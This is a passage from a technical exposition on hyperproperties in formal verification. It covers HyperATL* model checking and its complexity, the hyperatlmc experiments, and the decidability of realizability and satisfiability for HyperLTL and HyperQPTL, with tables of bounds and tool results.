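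The formula closely resembles strategic noninterference. For a fixed π, both describe a contest in which N and L try to match π and H tries to prevent it. Strategic noninterference requires that N and L can always force a match, and nondeducibility requires that H can never force a mismatch. If only one agent moves at a time, one side or the other always has a winning strategy, so the two requirements are equivalent. If the agents move simultaneously, there may be no winning strategy for either side. The one-step xor program illustrates all the cases under different timings.

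| Order of choices | GNI | Nondeducibility on strategies (HyperATL\* formula) | Strategic noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|
| H picks h, then N picks b | holds | holds | holds |
| both pick at the same time | holds | holds | fails |
| N picks b, then H picks h | holds | fails | fails |

When both pick at the same time, N can't guarantee any output and H can't avoid any. The last row is the four-run system. GNI has the same truth value in all three cases because the possible combinations of h, b and o are the same.

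### What each formula takes the environment to be

Choosing between these requirements mainly means choosing a model of where the secret inputs come from. The table's last column lists what the matching run, or the agents who build it, may depend on.

| Requirement | Source of the secret inputs | What the match may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| GNI | a sequence fixed in advance | the whole of both given runs |
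| GNI in brackets | a sequence that unfolds during the game | the given runs so far, plus any lookahead from the delay |
| Strategic noninterference | arbitrary moves | the whole of π, and π′ so far |
| Simulation security | arbitrary moves | both copies so far, including the latest step of the first |
| Nondeducibility, Wittbold and Johnson | a strategy that reacts to what the secret user observes | the user's entire strategy |
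| Nondeducibility, HyperATL\* formula | a strategy that reacts to the complete state | the user's entire strategy |

Clark and Hunt show in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs* that if a program is deterministic, considering user strategies adds nothing to considering fixed input sequences. A strategy, a deterministic program and a sequence of public inputs together produce a single run. The secret inputs on that run form a fixed sequence, and a user who entered that sequence would produce the same run.

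## How HyperATL* is model checked and what it costs

An algorithm by Beutner and Finkbeiner can always decide whether a given finite game structure satisfies a given HyperATL\* formula. Like the exact method for HyperLTL, it uses automata to eliminate the quantifiers one at a time. But in HyperATL\*, a coalition has to succeed against every choice of the other agents, so the automata must represent both sides of a game.

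### Why the method for ATL\* fails

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman published an algorithm for ATL\* in 2002 that uses tree automata, which accept or reject infinite trees instead of single sequences. To check whether a coalition A can enforce φ from a state s, the algorithm builds one automaton that accepts every tree of outcomes that some strategy of A produces from s, and another that accepts every tree whose branches all satisfy φ. If both accept the same tree, A can enforce φ from s.

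For ∀π. ⟨⟨N⟩⟩π′. G (o_π ↔ o_π′), the automaton for the body would have to accept the trees whose branches all have the same outputs as π. These trees depend on π, so no single automaton works for every π, and a system can have infinitely many runs, so we can't check each π in turn. *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing* (2023) describes the same obstacle for a related logic in which agents can share a strategy.

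### One automaton for each subformula

The algorithm computes the set of runs π for which N has a suitable strategy, instead of looking for strategies for a given π. It works from the inside of the formula outwards. For a subformula ψ that refers to runs π₁ to πₙ bound by quantifiers further out, it builds an automaton that reads n runs side by side, one n-tuple of states per step, and accepts exactly those combinations of runs for which ψ holds. Once the algorithm has eliminated all the quantifiers, there are no runs left to read, so the input to the last automaton is an infinite sequence of empty tuples. The formula is true if and only if the automaton accepts this sequence.

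These are alternating automata, whose transitions can combine next states with both "or" and "and". A transition to q₁ ∨ (q₂ ∧ q₃) means the automaton accepts the rest of the input if it would accept it from q₁, or from both q₂ and q₃. Each state has a number, and for a run to be accepting, the smallest number that occurs infinitely often must be even on every branch that the "and"s create.

The parts of a formula without quantifiers are easy to translate:

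- For a_π, the automaton looks at the first state of π and accepts or rejects.
- For ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂, a new initial state starts both automata, joined by "and".
- For ¬ψ, the algorithm exchanges "and" with "or" and raises every number by one.
- For X ψ, the automaton waits one step.
- For ψ₁ U ψ₂, a new state q either starts the automaton for ψ₂, or starts the one for ψ₁ and also returns to q. The state q has number 1, so the automaton can't put off ψ₂ forever.

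Each of these adds at most a few states. Negation takes little computation here, whereas complementing a Büchi automaton was the computationally demanding step in the exact method for HyperLTL. In HyperATL\*, the high complexity comes from the quantifiers.

### Eliminating a coalition quantifier

To handle ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π. ψ, the algorithm starts from the automaton for ψ, which reads π together with the outer runs. It builds one that no longer reads π:

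1. Turn the automaton for ψ into an equivalent deterministic automaton D.
2. Use pairs (s, q) as the new states, where s is the current state of π and q is the current state of D.
3. When the new automaton reads the next states of the outer runs, let D read them together with s and move to its next state q′. The next state of π depends on the agents' moves. Join the possibilities by "or" over the moves of A and by "and" over the moves of everyone else.

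Suppose there are two agents, H and N. H picks a bit h and N picks a bit b at the same time, and the system then moves to a state s_hb, so s₁₀ follows h = 1 and b = 0. For ⟨⟨N⟩⟩π, the transition is

((s₀₀, q′) ∧ (s₁₀, q′)) ∨ ((s₀₁, q′) ∧ (s₁₁, q′))

The left half covers the move b = 0 against both moves of H, and the right half does the same for b = 1. Other coalitions group the same four states differently. The table leaves out q′, which is the same everywhere.

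| Quantifier | Transition |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨N⟩⟩π | (s₀₀ ∧ s₁₀) ∨ (s₀₁ ∧ s₁₁) |
| ⟨⟨H⟩⟩π | (s₀₀ ∧ s₀₁) ∨ (s₁₀ ∧ s₁₁) |
| ∃π (both agents) | s₀₀ ∨ s₀₁ ∨ s₁₀ ∨ s₁₁ |
| ∀π (no agents) | s₀₀ ∧ s₀₁ ∧ s₁₀ ∧ s₁₁ |

Suppose the output is h xor b, as in the xor program, and N has to produce output 0. Only s₀₀ and s₁₁ have this output. Each half of N's transition contains one state with the wrong output, so the automaton rejects and N has no winning strategy. If N moves after H, the "and" over H's moves comes first, and the transition becomes (s₀₀ ∨ s₀₁) ∧ (s₁₀ ∨ s₁₁). Both halves now contain a state with output 0, so the automaton accepts. The xor program therefore satisfies strategic noninterference when H moves first but not when both agents move simultaneously.

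If the automaton accepts, its choice at each "or" gives a move for the coalition, and these moves form a winning strategy. Conversely, any winning strategy gives choices that lead the automaton to accept.

### One exponential or two

Making an alternating automaton deterministic takes two steps: removing its "and" branches, then removing its "or" branches. Each step can turn n states into roughly 2^(n log n). A coalition quantifier needs both steps, while a plain ∃ or ∀ needs only one.

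The "and"s must be removed because their branches could otherwise use different runs for π. For example, the formula ∃π. (X X a_π ∧ X X ¬a_π) is contradictory, but an alternating automaton for its body checks the two halves on separate branches. If the moves could differ between branches, one branch could follow a run where a holds at step 2 and the other a run where it doesn't, so the formula would wrongly come out true.

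The "or"s must be removed because the automaton may have to choose an option too early. The body of ⟨⟨N⟩⟩π. (X X a_π ∨ X X ¬a_π) is always true, but an automaton with "or"s can choose at the first step to check only one half. If H later decides whether a holds at step 2, either choice fails on one of the outcomes, and the algorithm would wrongly report that the formula is false. This can't happen with ∃π, because when all the agents cooperate there is only one outcome, and the automaton can choose the half that fits it. For ∀π. ψ, the algorithm uses the equivalent ¬∃π. ¬ψ, which adds two negations that take little computation.

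The order of the quantifiers also affects the complexity. Eliminating ∃ leaves a nondeterministic automaton, which has no "and" branching, so another ∃ directly outside it adds no exponential and a coalition quantifier there adds only one exponential. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π. ∃π′. ⟨⟨B⟩⟩π″ therefore has the same asymptotic complexity as the formula without ∃π′.

### The bounds

For a formula with all its quantifiers at the front, let k be the number of coalition quantifiers, not counting those for no agents or all agents, and let l be the number of plain quantifiers. The class m-EXPTIME contains the problems solvable in time bounded by a tower of m exponentials, and m-EXPSPACE is the same for memory. So 0-EXPTIME is polynomial time, and 0-EXPSPACE is polynomial space (PSPACE). The table gives Beutner and Finkbeiner's bounds for k ≥ 1.

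| | In formula size | In system size |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | (2k + l)-EXPTIME | (2k + l − 2)-EXPTIME |
| Better upper bound in some cases | (2k + l − 1)-EXPSPACE if l ≥ 1 | (2k + l − 3)-EXPSPACE if the outermost quantifier is plain |
| Lower bound | (2k + l − 1)-EXPSPACE-hard | (2k + l − 3)-EXPSPACE-hard |

The bounds in system size are lower because the algorithm determinizes the automaton for the quantifier-free body before combining it with the system, so the exponentials from that step apply only to the size of the formula.

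The better upper bound matches the lower bound wherever it applies. The bounds are also tight for formulas with a single coalition quantifier and no plain ones, where model checking takes time doubly exponential in the formula and polynomial in the system, as in ATL\*. A gap remains for formulas with two or more coalition quantifiers and no plain ones. All these bounds are for the hardest formulas with the given numbers of quantifiers, and formulas with the same quantifiers in a different order can be easier to check.

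### The cost of ∀π. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π′

Strategic noninterference has the form ∀π. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π′. ψ, so k and l are both 1. Let m be the length of ψ and n the number of states of the system. The sizes below leave out smaller factors.

1. The deterministic automaton for ψ has about 2^(2^m) states.
2. Eliminating ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π′ multiplies this by n. The result reads only π.
3. To eliminate ∀π, the algorithm negates this automaton and removes its "and"s. The new automaton is exponentially larger, so n now appears in an exponent, and m is under three exponentials.
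4. The algorithm then looks for a run of the system that the new automaton accepts, which would be a counterexample. The automaton has no "and"s left, so the search can generate its states as needed, using memory logarithmic in their number. This takes away one exponential.

The check therefore needs memory polynomial in n and doubly exponential in m, which agrees with the table. Checking an ordinary ∀∃ formula also takes memory polynomial in the size of the system, but only singly exponential in the size of the formula. Replacing "a run exists" with "these agents can bring it about" therefore adds an exponential in the size of the formula but not in the size of the system. Secrecy requirements are usually short and systems large, so this is more encouraging than the general bounds suggest. Still, algorithms that use polynomial memory can take exponential time.

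### Why brackets make it cheaper

In ∀π. ∃π′. ψ, eliminating ∃π′ combines the system with the automaton, and eliminating ∀π then makes that automaton exponentially larger. The bracketed formula [∀π. ∃π′] ψ avoids this exponential growth because the two copies of the system advance together and the algorithm eliminates both quantifiers in one step. The result is a parity game like the one between refuter and verifier.

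For a system with n states, the game has at most n² pairs of states, multiplied by the size of the deterministic automaton for ψ and by a factor for the intermediate positions where moves are chosen. If the formula is fixed, so are the automaton's size and the range of its numbers, and the game can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the system. This holds for any number of coalition quantifiers if a single pair of brackets encloses the whole prefix, although each quantifier adds another copy of the system. Measured in the length of the formula, the problem is complete for doubly exponential time.

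### Formulas that force long counters

The lower-bound proofs use formulas that describe computations of a Turing machine with limited memory. To check that one configuration of the machine follows from another, a formula has to compare each memory cell with the same cell in the next configuration. If the memory has M cells, these positions are M steps apart. A formula with n X operators can compare positions n steps apart, but the proofs need M to be vastly greater than the length of the formula.

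Beutner and Finkbeiner obtain them from a game in which a verifier writes down two counters and a refuter looks for mistakes. The small counter has n bits, and a formula can check it directly using X. The large counter has 2ⁿ bits. The verifier writes one of these bits at the start of each value of the small counter, and that value is the bit's address.

When a binary counter increases by one, a bit keeps its value exactly when some less significant bit was 0. The formula must check this rule for the large counter, but corresponding bits of successive values are n · 2ⁿ steps apart, too far to compare using X. The refuter may therefore flag one bit as breaking the rule, and the formula uses the address to find the same bit in the previous value and check whether the rule was broken. Since the verifier can't predict which bit will be flagged, its only winning strategy is to count correctly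 throughout.

The large counter returns to zero every n · 2ⁿ · 2^(2ⁿ) steps. This is 128 steps for n = 2 and about 687 billion for n = 5, although the formula grows only moderately. One coalition quantifier is enough to force such a counter. With a second quantifier, the verifier must produce a still longer counter, which the formula checks by using the first counter to measure it. Each further coalition quantifier thus adds two exponentials, whereas Rabe had shown earlier that each plain quantifier adds one.

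For the bounds in system size, the game structure marks every n-th step, so the formula can stay the same length for all n. The resulting bounds are two exponentials lower.

### What hyperatlmc checked

Because of these lower bounds, Beutner and Finkbeiner consider model checking for the full logic impractical. Their prototype, hyperatlmc, supports only formulas with all quantifiers in one pair of brackets, followed by a body without quantifiers. It translates programs written in a small language into game structures and passes the resulting parity games to an existing solver.

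This fragment includes simulation security, the game version of GNI, and HyperLTL formulas with only one kind of quantifier. Strategic noninterference is outside it, because π is complete before the agents start building π′. The tool could still prove strategic noninterference for some systems by checking the stronger formula with brackets.

The first tests use four small programs, P1 to P4, written to separate four requirements. The table gives each result with its time in milliseconds. GNI is in its bracketed form, with a delay of three steps.

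| Program | Same outputs on all runs | Plain noninterference | Simulation security | GNI in brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | holds, 12 | holds, 11 | holds, 12 | holds, 31 |
| P2 | fails, 41 | holds, 33 | holds, 34 | holds, 112 |
| P3 | fails, 21 | fails, 33 | holds, 31 | holds, 88 |
| P4 | fails, 57 | fails, 41 | fails, 54 | holds, 123 |

On P4, the witness depends on the next secret input, so the bracketed form of GNI holds only with a delay of at least two steps. If it had failed with a delay of three, GNI itself might still have held. For the other three requirements, a negative result is conclusive.

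Two more programs, Q1 and Q2, tested comparisons between runs at different speeds. Q1 is the output-flipping program described earlier, and the tool took 97 milliseconds to confirm that a scheduler can align its outputs. Q2 sets its output according to a public input, after a delay. Its outputs can't always be aligned, because different inputs lead to different outputs, but it satisfies noninterference with delays. This formula needs a safeguard against misaligned inputs, so Beutner and Finkbeiner marked the steps at which the program reads input and required the marks to line up.

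All these programs are tiny. In their 2021 paper, Beutner and Finkbeiner also ran Q1 with three increasing bit widths for its variables, and the check with delays took 0.8, 3.4 and 20.8 seconds. They report that the tool can handle systems with thousands of states, while the automatic strategy search of Coenen and colleagues, which used a constraint solver instead of a parity game, handled at most three states.

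## Building a system from a hyperproperty: which fragments are decidable

Synthesis looks for a strategy whose tree of runs, with one branch for every input sequence, satisfies a given formula. The formula is realizable if such a strategy exists. A strategy is a function f from finite input sequences to outputs. At step 0 the system outputs f(ε), where ε is the empty sequence. It then reads an input w₀, outputs f(w₀) at step 1, reads w₁, outputs f(w₀w₁), and so on.

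In this definition, the environment is the set of all input sequences, with no strategy of its own, and each quantifier ranges over that set. ∀π covers every sequence, including any that a hostile user might send, while ∃π requires only one, even if no real environment would ever supply it. A designer who writes "the agent can be shut down" as ∃π. F shutdown_π may therefore get an agent that shuts down only after one particular sequence of a thousand inputs.

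The designer also has to include every requirement in the formula, since no programmer is there to fill the gaps. Finkbeiner and colleagues give the example of a system that records a secret decision and later publishes it. Given only the functional requirements, an LTL synthesis tool built a system that changed its public output as soon as a decision was made. They got an acceptable solution only after adding a HyperLTL requirement that the public outputs of any two runs agree until one receives the command to publish.

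### GNI needs a source of chance

For every pair of runs π and π′, GNI requires a run π″ with the secret inputs of π and the visible behaviour of π′. Suppose the secret h is the only input. Then π″ has the same inputs as π, and since the inputs determine the run, π″ is π. So π must have the same outputs as π′. Because this holds for every pair, all runs must have the same output sequence.

If there is also a public input l, π″ takes h from π and l from π′. A strategy is deterministic, so only one run has these inputs, and its outputs must equal those of π′. Changing the secret must therefore never change the outputs. This is plain noninterference, even though GNI was meant to allow harmless nondeterminism.

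To get the weaker requirement back, the designer has to add a free input b that models chance and does not appear in the GNI formula. Like the xor program, a system that outputs h xor b one step later then satisfies GNI but not plain noninterference.

Because b is an ordinary input, the functional requirements must hold for every sequence of b, while the ∃ in GNI can be satisfied by any sequence that fits. The formula does not keep the onlooker from seeing b, or whoever supplies b from seeing h first, so the designer has to prevent both by other means.

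A constant output also satisfies GNI, so GNI is interesting for synthesis only when combined with other requirements. One such requirement could be that a recipient who knows b can recover h from the output.

Since every input sequence has a run, a designer who knows which inputs the witness should have can avoid ∃. Finkbeiner and colleagues do this for the dining cryptographers, where each pair of diners shares a secret bit. They compare a run where diner A paid with a run where diner B paid. If the bit shared by A and B differs between these runs and the other shared bits are the same, then the announcements of A and B must be the same. This formula has only universal quantifiers, but the designer must know in advance how the protocol will use the shared bits to write it.

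### Realizability and satisfiability side by side

The table combines the realizability results of Finkbeiner and colleagues with the satisfiability results of *Deciding Hyperproperties*. A star means any number of quantifiers.

| Formulas | Satisfiability | Realizability |
|---|---|---|
| one ∀ (LTL) | PSPACE-complete | doubly exponential time |
| ∃\* | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| ∃\*∀, with a single ∀ | PSPACE-complete | triply exponential time |
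| linear ∀\* | PSPACE-complete | decidable |
| ∀\* | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| ∃\*∀\*, with two or more ∀ | EXPSPACE-complete, or PSPACE-complete if the number of ∀s is bounded | undecidable |
| ∀\*∃\* | undecidable | undecidable |

Satisfiability is decidable for the ∀\*, ∃\* and ∃\*∀\* fragments because each reduces to LTL satisfiability. If a set of runs satisfies a ∀\* formula, so does any single run from it, which means it is enough to look for one run. For ∃\*, a single run with a separate copy of the propositions for each variable can represent all the witnesses. For ∃\*∀\*, the set needs to contain only the witnesses for the existential quantifiers, so the universal quantifiers need to range only over those. With n existential and m universal quantifiers, there are nᵐ combinations to write out, which explains the higher complexity.

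A strategy tree has a branch for every input sequence, so it can't leave out inconvenient runs in this way. This is why two universal quantifiers can make synthesis undecidable while satisfiability stays easy.

### Formulas that ask for particular branches

The realizability proofs use a condition D(A → C), which requires that the outputs in C agree on any two runs up to and including the first step where some input in A differs. When A contains all inputs and C contains all outputs, every strategy tree satisfies this condition.

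An ∃\* formula is realizable exactly when it is satisfiable together with this condition for all inputs and outputs. Given a set of runs that satisfies both, the strategy follows one of these runs for as long as the inputs match it, and sets all outputs to false once the inputs match none of them. The strategy tree contains many additional runs, but they can't violate a formula without a ∀. The condition is needed because some formulas are satisfiable but not realizable. For example, no system realizes ∃π. ∃π′. o_π ∧ ¬o_π′, because a system produces its first output before it reads any input, so that output is the same on every run.

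For ∃\*∀ formulas, Finkbeiner and colleagues use two processes. A guesser, which receives no inputs, outputs a complete run for each existential variable. A responder receives the real inputs and produces the real outputs. An added LTL condition requires the responder's outputs to match those of a guessed run whenever the real inputs match that run's inputs, which ensures that the guessed runs are branches of the responder's tree.

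The order of the quantifiers requires that the guesser's runs not depend on the universally quantified run, and they can't, because the guesser sees nothing. The responder has all the information the guesser has and more. The two can therefore be ordered by how much information they have. Algorithms for building several processes at once work when such an ordering exists, so the problem is decidable.

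### Two processes that see different inputs

With two universal quantifiers, a formula can describe processes that can't be ordered by the inputs they receive. If the inputs are a and b and the outputs are c and d, the conditions D({a} → {c}) and D({b} → {d}) say that c may depend only on a, and d only on b. A strategy that satisfies both conditions amounts to two separate processes that each receive one input. The rest of the formula can be any LTL requirement on the two processes together. Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1990 that no algorithm can decide whether such a pair of processes exists. As with the partially informed players in verification games, each process has to allow for what the other may have received.

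Some formulas with several universal quantifiers avoid this difficulty, including those in the linear fragment. Each formula in this fragment amounts to an LTL requirement plus, for each output, a list of the inputs it may depend on. These lists can be ordered so that each contains the one before. Plain noninterference with one observer is in the fragment because public outputs may depend only on l, and all other outputs on both l and h. Adding a second observer with different public inputs can take the specification outside the fragment.

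The lists sometimes have to be chosen carefully so that they can be ordered. In an example from Finkbeiner and colleagues, the inputs are a and b. Output c may depend only on a, d always equals c, and e repeats b one step later. If e may depend only on b, the lists {a} and {b} can't be ordered, because neither contains the other. Letting e depend on both inputs fixes this without allowing any new behavior, because the LTL part already forces e to repeat b. An algorithm can check whether a proposed set of lists is equivalent to the original formula, since this compares two formulas with only universal quantifiers.

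### Dominoes in a strategy tree

The proof that ∀∃ formulas are undecidable uses Post's correspondence problem. Given a finite set of dominoes, each with a word on the top and a word on the bottom, the problem is to decide whether some finite sequence of them, with repeats allowed, spells the same word along the top and bottom. No algorithm can decide this for every set of dominoes. *Deciding Hyperproperties* uses the following set.

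| Domino | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | baa |
| 2 | ab | aa |
| 3 | bba | bb |

The sequence 3, 2, 3, 1 is a solution, with bbaabbbaa in both rows.

To turn this into a satisfiability question, we encode two rows in each run, one letter of each per step, with marks where dominoes begin and blanks after the end. LTL can easily express that the rows are equal and finite. Expressing that they consist of valid dominoes is harder, because the top and bottom of a domino can start arbitrarily far apart. In the solution above, the last domino starts at the ninth letter on the top and at the seventh on the bottom.

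A ∀∃ formula avoids this by checking only the first domino, which always starts at step 0 in both rows. It requires that:

- some run has two equal rows that start with a domino and end at the same step
- every run is either blank or starts with a valid domino, and is blank from some step on
- for every run that starts with a domino, there is another run that is the same except that this domino is gone and both rows have moved up.

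The solution then forces the following runs to exist.

| Run | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| complete solution | bbaabbbaa | bbaabbbaa |
| without the first domino (3) | abbbaa | aabbbaa |
| without the next (2) | bbaa | bbbaa |
| without the next (3) | a | baa |
| without the last (1) | blank | blank |

Each row of the table confirms one domino, and the process must end because the words are finite. The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when the dominoes have a solution, so an algorithm for satisfiability would solve Post's problem.

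For realizability, the proof must also deal with all the branches that the tree contains anyway. *Realizing ω-regular Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) does this with a system that has one input bit, i. Run n is the branch where i is false for the first n steps and true from then on. Run 0 must contain the complete solution. Run n outputs filler for n steps and then the solution without its first n dominoes. The formula requires run n to have run n + 1 as its witness and does not constrain other branches.

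The filler is necessary because runs n and n + 1 have the same inputs before step n, so their outputs must agree up to and including step n. Run n + 1 can start its own text only after that. A single ∀ followed by a single ∃ is enough for this construction, because the inputs identify the run with the complete solution.

The formula also specifies the witness's inputs exactly, and a run with those inputs always exists, so one could replace ∃π′ with ∀π′ and make the description of π′ a premise. This gives a second proof that realizability is undecidable for two universal quantifiers, without mention of separate processes.

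These results rule out an algorithm that decides realizability for every formula of a given shape. A particular formula may still be easy, and GNI on its own is trivially realizable.

### How undecidable satisfiability is

The domino proof shows that satisfiability is at least as hard as the halting problem, but for full HyperLTL it is much harder. In *HyperLTL Satisfiability is Σ¹₁-complete, HyperCTL\* Satisfiability is Σ²₁-complete*, Fortin, Kuijer and colleagues (2021) proved that HyperLTL satisfiability is exactly as hard as the hardest Σ¹₁ problems. A Σ¹₁ problem is to decide whether some infinite object, such as an infinite set of numbers, passes a test stated with quantifiers over the natural numbers. No program can list all the satisfiable formulas, even with an oracle that solves the halting problem.

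Formulas that force infinitely many runs make this possible. For example, consider

∀π. ∃π′. F (a_π ∧ X a_π′) ∧ G (a_π → X G ¬a_π)

One formula requires that *a* holds exactly once on every run, and that for each run there is another where *a* holds one step later. Any set of runs that satisfies the formula is infinite. No finite system satisfies it, because a finite system that can delay *a* arbitrarily long can also delay it forever. No strategy realizes it either, even with unlimited memory. Only finitely many inputs are possible at each step, so if *a* occurs on every branch, there is a latest step at which it occurs on any branch. For a branch where *a* occurs at that step, there is no other branch where it occurs one step later.

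In their paper on MGHyper, a tool that searches for sets of runs, Finkbeiner and colleagues had placed satisfiability at the level of the halting problem. They relied on a search through larger and larger finite sets, which never finds a set for a formula like the one above. *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable, HyperCTL\* is Even Harder* confirms that this lower level is correct if one asks only for finite systems. Allowing only runs that end in a repeating loop does not make the problem any easier.

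Finkbeiner reports that a program can detect every unsatisfiable formula whose body is a safety property, for instance by using a theorem prover for first-order logic, although it may run forever on satisfiable ones. The body of GNI is a safety property, so if GNI contradicts a system's functional requirements and these are also safety properties, the program will eventually find the contradiction. But requirements that don't contradict each other may still be unrealizable.

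### Quantifying over propositions

HyperQPTL, which can also quantify over the truth values of a proposition, has its own map. The example that *Realizing ω-regular Hyperproperties* uses most is a common deadline:

∃b. ∀π. F b ∧ (¬b U e_π)

Here b is a sequence of truth values that is the same for all runs, and e must occur on every run by the time b first holds. HyperLTL can't express this. In a strategy tree, however, the formula requires only that e eventually occurs on every branch. With finitely many inputs per step, a common deadline then exists.

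Realizability depends mainly on the number of universal quantifiers over runs:

- With none, it is decidable.
- With one, it is decidable if no ∃ follows a ∀ among the quantifiers before it, and only quantifiers over propositions come after it. The deadline formula has this form.
- With two or more, it is undecidable in general, but decidable for a linear fragment defined as for HyperLTL.

Whether HyperQPTL satisfiability is decidable depends only on the quantifiers over runs, but for realizability the quantifiers over propositions also matter. Realizability is already undecidable for the prefix ∀q. ∃p. ∀π. The sequences q and p can encode the inputs and outputs of two runs, and the formula can use ∀π to check that these runs are real branches of the tree. The prefix can therefore simulate ∀π. ∃π′, so the domino proof applies. Even in the decidable fragments, no tower of exponentials of fixed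 height bounds the computation needed, because these fragments contain QPTL, the corresponding logic for single runs.

### Why HyperATL\* model checking stays decidable

HyperATL\* model checking would include synthesis if a formula could require the outcomes of a single strategy to satisfy a hyperproperty together. Beutner and Finkbeiner left such formulas out for this reason. In a game structure where one agent, E, picks the inputs and another, N, picks the outputs, with no restrictions on either, every strategy f from the definition of realizability is a strategy for N, and its outcomes are the branches of the tree. So φ is realizable exactly when N has a single strategy whose outcomes together satisfy φ.

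Consider a system that must repeat its secret input h one step later and also show the same output on every run. No strategy can do both. But because each HyperATL\* quantifier brings a new strategy, the following formula is true in the game just described:

⟨⟨N⟩⟩π. ⟨⟨N⟩⟩π′. G (h_π ↔ X o_π) ∧ G (o_π ↔ o_π′)

On π, N repeats the secret. On π′, N uses another strategy, which ignores the secret and copies the outputs of π. The formula does not require a single strategy that could do both. This limitation lets the model-checking algorithm work with automata that read a fixed number of runs, whereas synthesis has to consider a whole tree at once.

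### Searching for small systems

If the designer limits the number of states, synthesis becomes decidable for every HyperLTL formula, because only finitely many systems fit within the limit and a computer could model check each one. Fixing the state graph in advance and only removing transitions has the same effect.

Trying every system is hopeless in practice. With eight states and three input bits, there are 8⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, ways to choose the transitions alone. Bounded synthesis instead describes the unknown system by constraints and leaves the search to a solver. For a formula ∀π₁ … ∀πₙ. ψ, it works as follows:

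1. Choose a number of states. The transitions and the output in each state are the unknowns.
2. Combine n copies of the unknown system with an automaton for ψ. The automaton accepts a combination of runs if none of its own paths visits a rejecting state infinitely often.
3. Ask the solver to choose the unknowns and to attach a number to every reachable state of this combination. Along each transition the number may not fall, and it must rise whenever the automaton enters a rejecting state. This is possible only if no loop contains a rejecting state, so the system satisfies the formula.
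4. If there is no solution, increase the number of states and try again.

The search finds a system whenever a finite one exists, but it never ends if none does. Finkbeiner and colleagues therefore run a second search for reasons why the formula is unrealizable. Sometimes two input sequences are enough to show this. For example, if the system must repeat its secret while showing the same output on every run, no strategy works for both "always true" and "always false".

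In other cases, the inputs have to react to the system. The formula ∀π. F (i_π ↔ o_π) requires the output to equal the input at some step. For any finite list of input sequences, some strategy succeeds on all of them, but an environment that always sets the input to the opposite of the current output defeats every strategy. The second search is for an environment that chooses the inputs of k runs at once, reacting to their outputs. For each k, this is an ordinary LTL synthesis problem.

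Their tool, BoSyHyper, handles formulas with only universal quantifiers. In the table, "delayed" means outputs depend only on earlier inputs, as in the definition above, and "immediate" means they may also depend on the current input. A dash marks a missing result.

| Specification | Result | States, delayed / immediate | Seconds, delayed / immediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion, symmetric | unrealizable | – | 1.9 / 2.0 |
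| The same with a tie-breaking input | realizable | 3 / 3 | 1.7 / 1.6 |
| The same without unrequested grants | realizable | 9 / 5 | 1,802.7 / 5.2 |
| Bus, input never affects the data sent | unrealizable | – | 75.2 / 69.6 |
| Bus, no leak lasts arbitrarily long | realizable | 8 / 8 | 24.1 / 33.9 |
| Dining cryptographers | realizable | – / 1 | – / 82.4 |

Symmetric mutual exclusion is unrealizable because two clients may always send their requests at the same time. Swapping the clients then leaves the inputs unchanged, so the system must grant access to both or to neither, and the other requirements forbid both outcomes. An extra tie-breaking input solves the problem as b does for GNI, by giving the matching run something in which it can differ.

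A later version of the underlying tool, BoSy, also accepts HyperQPTL. It took 9.5 seconds to build an arbiter that shares a resource among three clients and meets a deadline requirement. It did not find one for four clients in reasonable time.

### Finding the system and its witnesses together

For ∀\*∃\* formulas, Coenen and colleagues search for two machines, the system and the verifier's strategy from the verification game. The strategy chooses the inputs for the witness runs. The designer limits the number of states in each machine and the number of steps the strategy can look ahead. A solution is a system together with a certificate that it meets the requirement.

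They tried this on a simplified mutual exclusion protocol. Without any hyperproperty, the tool found a system with two or three states in less than a second.

| Requirements | System states | Strategy states | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | 3 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Symmetry, no unrequested grants | 3 | 1 | 3.9 |
| Wait-freedom, no unrequested grants | 3 | 3 | 46 |
| Symmetry and wait-freedom, no unrequested grants | 3 | 1 and 3 | 840 |

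Synthesis from two requirements together took about 18 times as long as from the harder one alone, although the resulting system needed no more states. For the dining cryptographers, the solver quickly found the strategy when given the protocol, but timed out when it had to find both. Coenen and colleagues acknowledge that synthesis works "at a vastly smaller scale" than model checking with strategies supplied by the user.

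A failed search for a ∀\*∃\* formula is also harder to interpret. The limits may be too low, the formula may be unrealizable, or it may be realizable but no limits would let the search find a system. One example of the last case is ∀π. ∃π′. a_π′ ↔ F a_π, the formula for which no fixed lookahead is enough. If a is an input, every system satisfies this formula, but the joint search never succeeds.

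## Restricting a given system so that it meets a hyperproperty

Engineers often already have a system and only want to restrict it. Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner (2021), in *Controller Synthesis for Hyperproperties*, study this problem for HyperLTL. They start from a plant, a finite system in which every transition is either controllable or uncontrollable. A controller may delete controllable transitions, subject to three conditions:

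- All uncontrollable transitions stay.
- Every state keeps at least one outgoing transition, so the system never gets stuck.
- The remaining runs satisfy a given HyperLTL formula.

This problem is decidable for every order of quantifiers, unlike synthesis from a formula alone. A plant with m controllable transitions has at most 2ᵐ restricted versions, so a program can model check each one. However, 30 controllable transitions allow up to about a billion versions.

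The number of versions is finite because the controller has no memory of its own, so any transition it deletes is gone for good, whatever happened before. Suppose a plant starts in a state where *a* is true, and at each step it can either stay there or leave forever for a state where *a* is false. No deletion keeps *a* true for exactly two steps. If the option to stay is deleted, *a* is true for one step, and if the option to leave is deleted, it is true forever. A designer can build memory into the plant by making one copy of its states for each value of a counter. The problem remains decidable for any fixed amount of memory, but with unbounded memory it would include synthesis from a formula alone.

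### Repairing the three-run system

Deleting runs can break a ∀∃ requirement, but it can also repair one. Take the three runs that remained of the xor program after a developer had removed one:

| Secret | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 |

GNI fails because no run combines secret 1 with output 0. A controller can't add that run, but it can delete the run with secret 0 and output 0. That was the only run with output 0, so no remaining run requires a match with that output. The output is now 1 whatever the secret is, so GNI holds.

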